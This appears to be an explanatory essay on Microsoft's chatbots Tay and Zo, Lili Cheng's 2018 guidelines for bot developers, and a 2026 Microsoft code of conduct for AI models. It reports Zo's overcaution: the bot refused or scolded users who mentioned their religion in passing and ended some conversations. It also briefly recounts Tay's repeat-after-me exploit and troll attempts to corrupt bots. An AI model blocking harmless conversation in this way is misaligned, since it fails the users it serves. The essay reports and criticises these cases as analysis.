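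Part of her complaint is about tone, which Microsoft could have fixed easily. When a user persisted, one of Zo's parting lines was "like im better than u bye." Zo could have stayed out of religious arguments without scolding anyone by briefly expressing sympathy and then changing the subject.

Other companies said they had found less drastic defenses. The chatbot developer Automat told Quartz it used models to distinguish angry customers from people swearing at a bot for no reason. Pandorabots, which hosts chatbots, let a bot remember details within one conversation but required a human supervisor to approve anything it would repeat to everyone. Its chief executive said trolls from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and failed. Requiring approval would protect a chatbot from learning abuse without banning any subject, though it wouldn't help if the abuse was already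 in the training data.

Quartz's headline goes too far in calling Zo "even worse" than Tay, which denied the Holocaust and harassed women in public. But Stuart-Ulin shows that Microsoft set Zo's limits too crudely, and that some of the people those limits hurt belonged to the groups Tay had insulted.

### How far to trust the tests

These tests were small and informal. Reporters had reason to look for faults and print the most striking ones, and none reported how many conversations went well. The tests show that both kinds of mistake happened, but not how often.

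Microsoft's word "rare" doesn't settle this either. By 2018 the company claimed more than 100 million conversations with Zo, so even if only one in 100,000 had gone badly wrong, that would be more than 1,000 conversations. BuzzFeed got its result so early in a chat that it suggests a higher rate, but a single chat is very little evidence.

We also can't compare the tests to see whether Zo improved, because the testers used different questions in different years and Microsoft changed Zo after at least two of the articles. Zo seems to have avoided a public disaster on Tay's scale, which counts in favor of the restrictions. But Microsoft said in 2017 that nobody had mounted a coordinated attack, so it is hard to know whether the restrictions would have withstood one. Private messaging may have protected Zo more than the restrictions did, because it gave trolls so little to gain.

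### Who explained the restrictions

Nobody at Microsoft seems to have explained in public why Zo had these particular rules. At launch, an unnamed spokesperson told Bloomberg and Fortune that the company was experimenting with a new chatbot through its "continued learning" and wanted to improve its conversational abilities. The official introduction added only that Zo had "strong checks and balances" to protect it from exploitation. Another unnamed spokesperson used much the same phrase with Quartz in 2018 and said Microsoft designed Zo to guide users toward topics "she can better engage on".

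The named executives were no more specific. David Forstrom, Microsoft's director of conversational computing, told VentureBeat in October 2016 that Tay was "a learning experience for us", but he was answering a question about whether Tay might return. In March 2017 Xuedong Huang, a senior AI researcher at the company, told a conference that Microsoft hadn't done "a super, super good job" with Tay and was doing "a much better job" with Zo. *One year after Tay, Microsoft is still big on bots* (Wheelwright, 2017) reports the talk but does not quote him on what had changed.

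The link between Zo's caution and Tay's failure came mostly from reporters. eWEEK's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* used the words "seemingly learning its lesson". They were probably right, but the caution may also have come from Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese-language chatbot, whose software Zo was built on. A week before Zo made the news, Microsoft had confirmed that Xiaoice avoided certain subjects (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). VentureBeat noted that Xiaoice had dodged questions about Tiananmen Square. Microsoft therefore already had some experience of making a chatbot avoid politics, for reasons unrelated to Tay.

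Cheng does not appear to have spoken publicly about Zo's limits. The announcement that introduced Zo quotes her, but only on Microsoft's tools for developers. She came closest in November 2018, when she wrote on Microsoft's official blog that lessons from Zo and other projects had shaped the company's advice on chatbots. She added that a bot for ordering pizza should avoid "sensitive topics such as race, gender, religion and politics". The list is very close to Zo's, but her reason was that a bot should stick to what its makers designed it to do. Microsoft designed Zo for casual conversation, where people's religion often comes up.

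Any link between Cheng's lessons from Tay and Zo's rules is therefore an inference, and the lessons could be used to justify those rules or to criticize them. She had said that Tay's makers needed to think more about users and social norms. A team that did so might have expected people to bait a chatbot about Hitler, and made it refuse. It might equally have seen that someone who is bullied for being Muslim isn't trying to start an argument about religion.

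## The guidance Cheng published for other developers

On 14 November 2018, when Zo had been running for two years, Microsoft published a blog post in which Cheng introduced ten guidelines for people who build chatbots and virtual assistants. Customers had been asking the company for advice. Cheng was by then corporate vice president for conversational AI, and her group made the Bot Framework, Microsoft's tools for building chatbots. According to VentureBeat, more than 360,000 developers were using Microsoft's bot-building service.

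It is unclear how much of the guidelines Cheng wrote herself. In the post she wrote "we" throughout and credited work from across the company. Microsoft's *Summary and resources*, part of a training course for developers, calls the document "Lili Cheng's publication", but Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* (2019) credits her only with announcing it. She probably led or presented a group's work.

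### The ten guidelines

Cheng's main argument was that people won't use technology they don't trust. She added that a chatbot speaks for the company that runs it, so a customer who stops trusting the bot may stop trusting the company. She called the guidelines, *Responsible bots*, "our current thoughts" and wrote that Microsoft still had more questions than answers. On the page introducing them, Microsoft warns that they aren't legal advice and refers developers to six broader AI principles from January 2018.

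Packt lists all ten guidelines. In brief, they tell developers to:

1. State what the bot is for, and take special care if it could seriously affect people's lives.
2. Tell people that they are dealing with a bot.
3. Pass the conversation smoothly to a person when the bot is out of its depth.
4. Respect cultural norms and guard against misuse.
5. Make the bot reliable.
6. Treat people fairly.
7. Respect users' privacy.
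8. Handle data securely.
9. Make the bot accessible to as many people as possible.
10. Accept responsibility for what the bot does.

The last of these answers the question of who is responsible for thinking about users, which Cheng had left open in 2016. By 2018, Microsoft was giving other developers much the same advice Sinders had given it after Tay failed.

The advice on purpose, misuse, handing conversations over to a person and reliability is most relevant to Tay and Zo. Microsoft's training course explains this advice at greater length than the blog post, but the course lists no author, so the wording may not be Cheng's.

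### Giving a bot a limited purpose

Cheng advised developers to work out what good a bot will do, and for whom, before designing it. Packt's summary lists health care, education, employment and finance as areas that need special care. In such cases, Cheng wrote, her colleagues had learned to ask whether people should be involved to supply "judgement, expertise and empathy".

Cheng next advises developers to keep the bot to its job, as in the example of the pizza bot that stays out of politics and religion. In the course, Microsoft's *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* calls more open conversation "high-risk" because it requires a lot of prewritten content and substantial monitoring. By that standard, Microsoft was badly unprepared for Tay. The advice is less helpful to developers who have already decided to build a social chatbot, because it has no narrow job.

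### Preventing misuse

Cheng recommended two Microsoft tools in the post. One was a set of classifiers, included with the Bot Framework, that detect offensive messages and can stop some abuse before anyone sees it. The other was Azure Application Insights, which helps developers repair a bot after an error by letting them trace what it did and find the cause.

The course teaches developers to filter both what users type and what the bot replies. That would have given Microsoft two chances to stop the repeat-after-me exploit, once when a user typed a slur and again before Tay published it. A block on the word "Hitler" would have caught the reply about Ricky Gervais. But no ordinary list of banned words would stop a chatbot from calling feminism a "cancer", so Microsoft would have needed a classifier that could recognize the insult from the whole sentence.

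Microsoft also advises developers to start with broad filters, "erring on the side of caution", and to adjust them as they learn from users. It recommends avoiding controversial topics almost entirely. Microsoft did much the same with Zo, but it adjusted slowly, and in 2018 Zo was still brushing off a mention of a bar mitzvah. The course has no advice on how to answer someone who mentions their religion in passing, which was the problem Quartz had found.

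Better classifiers might have helped, but Zo already used machine learning as well as rules, and it still confused friendly remarks with hostile ones.

The rest of the advice on misuse is about people. Developers should publish and enforce a code of conduct for users, give users a way to report abuse, and never leave moderation entirely to bots, because some cases need human judgment. The course also recommends a diverse team, whose members can raise problems before release that developers from one background might miss. Tay's user studies had included diverse groups, according to Peter Lee, so this precaution has limits.

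### Handing over to a person

According to Packt, a bot should be able to transfer a conversation to a human moderator as soon as the user asks, because people who feel trapped quickly lose trust. Microsoft's course *Ensure your bot is reliable* is a little less strict. It says a bot doesn't have to transfer the user immediately every time they demand a human, but should always recognize when it needs help.

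Cheng had explained the reasoning in August 2018, when Risman interviewed her for the software company Intercom in *Microsoft's Lili Cheng on making bots more human*. She said a "person in the loop" was one of the most common things her team had companies add to their bots. An insurance company, for example, doesn't have nearly as much data on customers' conversations as Google or Amazon, so it can't predict everything people will ask. If its bot does only one thing, the company "might not learn what your customers really want", and customers learn not to ask for more. Cheng's solution was to let people ask for anything and have an employee handle what the bot couldn't.

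This can fit with her advice three months later that a bot should stick to what its makers designed it to do, though the two seem to conflict. If a person is available, the bot can answer a narrow range of questions while the company still hears all the others, but without one, a customer who asks anything else just gets a refusal.

Zo's users were in that position. None of the reporters who tested Zo described being passed to a human, and when they persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo sometimes ended the conversation. Cheng was advising businesses, though, which can justify paying staff to keep a customer. Doing the same for a free chatbot as busy as Zo would have been very expensive for Microsoft.

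Zo's developers could presumably still see the messages it refused to engage with, so the refusals didn't completely hide users' interests. But the developers couldn't learn how users would have responded to a better answer, and a teenager whom Zo had scolded for mentioning Islam would probably not mention it again.

Some of Cheng's other advice would have been much easier to follow. She told Risman that it was important to "give the consumer ways to correct the conversation". She was talking about misunderstandings in text chat, such as a reply to the wrong message, but Zo's refusals were often misunderstandings too. If Zo had asked what the user meant, someone who was bullied for being Muslim could have explained that they wanted sympathy, not a religious debate.

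### Matching personality to setting

Cheng also told Risman that whether a bot needs a personality depends on where people use it. Microsoft's translator bot in Skype had very little personality, because a character would get in the way of the two people talking. A bot her team worked on with the insurer Progressive took the character of Flo, the company's established persona, and Cheng thought such a character could change to suit a teenage or older audience. She said a very social personality would be inappropriate in a business setting, as would a "stodgy business persona" in a social one.

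Zo mostly followed this rule, since it chatted in the slang of its young users, but its stock refusals did not. A lecture on why one shouldn't casually discuss politics is stodgy for a teenager on a messaging app.

### Testing and reliability

Chatbots of this kind work with probabilities, so they will sometimes be wrong. Microsoft tells developers to decide early what error rate they can accept and to keep measuring the actual rate after launch, because performance can change with new users and new settings. The acceptable rate depends on the bot's job. In the course's example, a bot for army recruitment must make far fewer errors than one that helps people choose socks.

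The course warns that developers may think they have tested everything a user could do, and find out otherwise "within days if not minutes of deployment". The passage doesn't mention Tay, but it describes Tay's first day very well. It also supports Lee's claim that nobody can predict all misuse before a launch.

Microsoft does not seem to have publicly applied this standard to Zo, since it called the chatbot's offensive answers "rare" without saying how often they occurred or what rate it would accept.

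### Whether the guidelines came from Tay

Cheng did not name Tay in the post. She wrote that she had worked on conversational software since Comic Chat in 1995, and that lessons from "those experiences", together with more recent work on "tools such as Cortana and Zo", had helped shape the guidelines.

In VentureBeat's account that week, however, Cheng seems to be talking about Tay. VentureBeat retells Tay's failure at length, calls it a turning point for Microsoft, and says that ethical bot building had been "top of mind" at the company ever since. It then quotes Cheng on the lessons of "[our] experiences", with an ellipsis in place of the mention of Cortana and Zo.

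The shortened quotation is misleading, but VentureBeat may have been right about Tay's influence. "Such as" allows for other projects, and Cheng had talked publicly about the lessons of Tay in 2016 and 2017. Zo was Tay's successor, so some of what Microsoft learned from it probably began with Tay. Microsoft also had an obvious reason not to mention Tay, its worst chatbot, while asking customers to trust its chatbots.

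None of this shows which guidelines, if any, came from Tay. The advice on misuse is the most likely to have. The advice to hand over to a person looks more like a lesson from business customers, whom Cheng was discussing when she recommended it to Risman. When Risman asked her about the criticism that chatbots had attracted a few years earlier, she talked about 1995 and said Microsoft had been too early.

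### How Microsoft used the guidelines

In its 2019 account, Microsoft claimed that the guidelines had begun to play "a central role" in its own development work. Its example was an assistant that emailed potential customers to find out whether they were interested in Microsoft's products. The marketing team applied three of the guidelines:

- **Purpose:** Before building the assistant, the team wrote a document setting out its tasks, its expected benefits and the business results they wanted. This helped them drop unnecessary features and plan for unusual cases.
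- **Handing over to a person:** The assistant flagged a conversation for an employee if it couldn't work out what the customer wanted, or if the customer asked for something outside its program, such as a student who wanted information but had no plans to buy. The employee could reply or tell the assistant what to do next.
- **Reliability:** The team watched a regularly updated dashboard of measures, including how accurately the assistant identified customers' intentions, and checked the effect of each change.

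The hand-over also gave the team a safer way to teach the assistant, because a person chose what it learned, much as at Pandorabots. Employees could pick out key phrases from a difficult conversation and use them to train the assistant for similar conversations.

The example is weak evidence that the guidelines work. Microsoft chose it and gave no results, and a sales assistant that writes private emails is very different from Tay. The company didn't describe how the team had applied the guideline on norms and misuse, or mention Zo, which it retired that year.

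### What Microsoft staff have said about Tay since

Microsoft's staff have been more willing to credit Tay in later years. Sarah Bird, who led the engineering side of the company's responsible AI work, called Tay "a very important learning experience in the company" in CTech's *Bird's eye view* (2023). David Forstrom had said almost the same in 2016. CTech adds that Microsoft set up Bird's department because of Tay, but doesn't quote her saying so.

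IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* also traces the company's internal rules to Tay's failure, though the link is again the reporter's. In this account, Nadella's 2016 article on AI safeguards led to an advisory ethics committee called Aether in 2017 and an Office of Responsible AI with power to enforce policy in 2018. Natasha Crampton, who headed the office, said that Microsoft had previously "focused heavily on the capability" of its technology and now tried to explain the limitations too. Cheng had recommended in 2018 that developers explain their bots' limitations, but neither article mentions her.

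Bird's interview also shows that the lessons were hard to put into practice. She said that the first version of Microsoft's internal standard, from 2019, amounted to telling teams to "make the system fair" with little guidance on how. Several of the ten guidelines have the same problem. By 2023 her team had a 20-page guide to classifying hate speech, written for expert linguists, and had set up the language model GPT-4 to score conversations against it automatically.

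Even so, soon after Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, the chatbot told users in long conversations that it loved them. Bird said that the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users", which is close to Lee's defence of Tay. Unlike Tay's team, hers had planned for this. They studied examples of failures every day and changed the system's instructions, and Microsoft kept the chatbot online.

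### Microsoft's rules for its own models in 2026

Microsoft now has a central review to check that teams have dealt with risks before a release, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. On 14 September 2026, its AI division also published the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft of rules for the models it builds itself. Revell (2026) noted in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long.

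Gibson (2026) summarized the code in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. Neither users nor the businesses that deploy a model can lift the code's absolute prohibitions on helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, making malicious deepfakes, evading human oversight and resisting shutdown. The code ranks above users' wishes, and models must not let web pages or other outside material change its core rules. A model and any other AI system it delegates work to must stay within the assigned task.

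The 2026 draft's rule about staying within the task resembles Cheng's advice that a bot should stick to its job. But in 2018 Microsoft worried that a bot would say something offensive about a subject it had no need to discuss, while the draft is mostly about models that can take actions and might do more than anyone asked.

Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published that revision. Gibson mentions neither Tay nor Cheng, who works in Microsoft's research arm, not the division that wrote the code.
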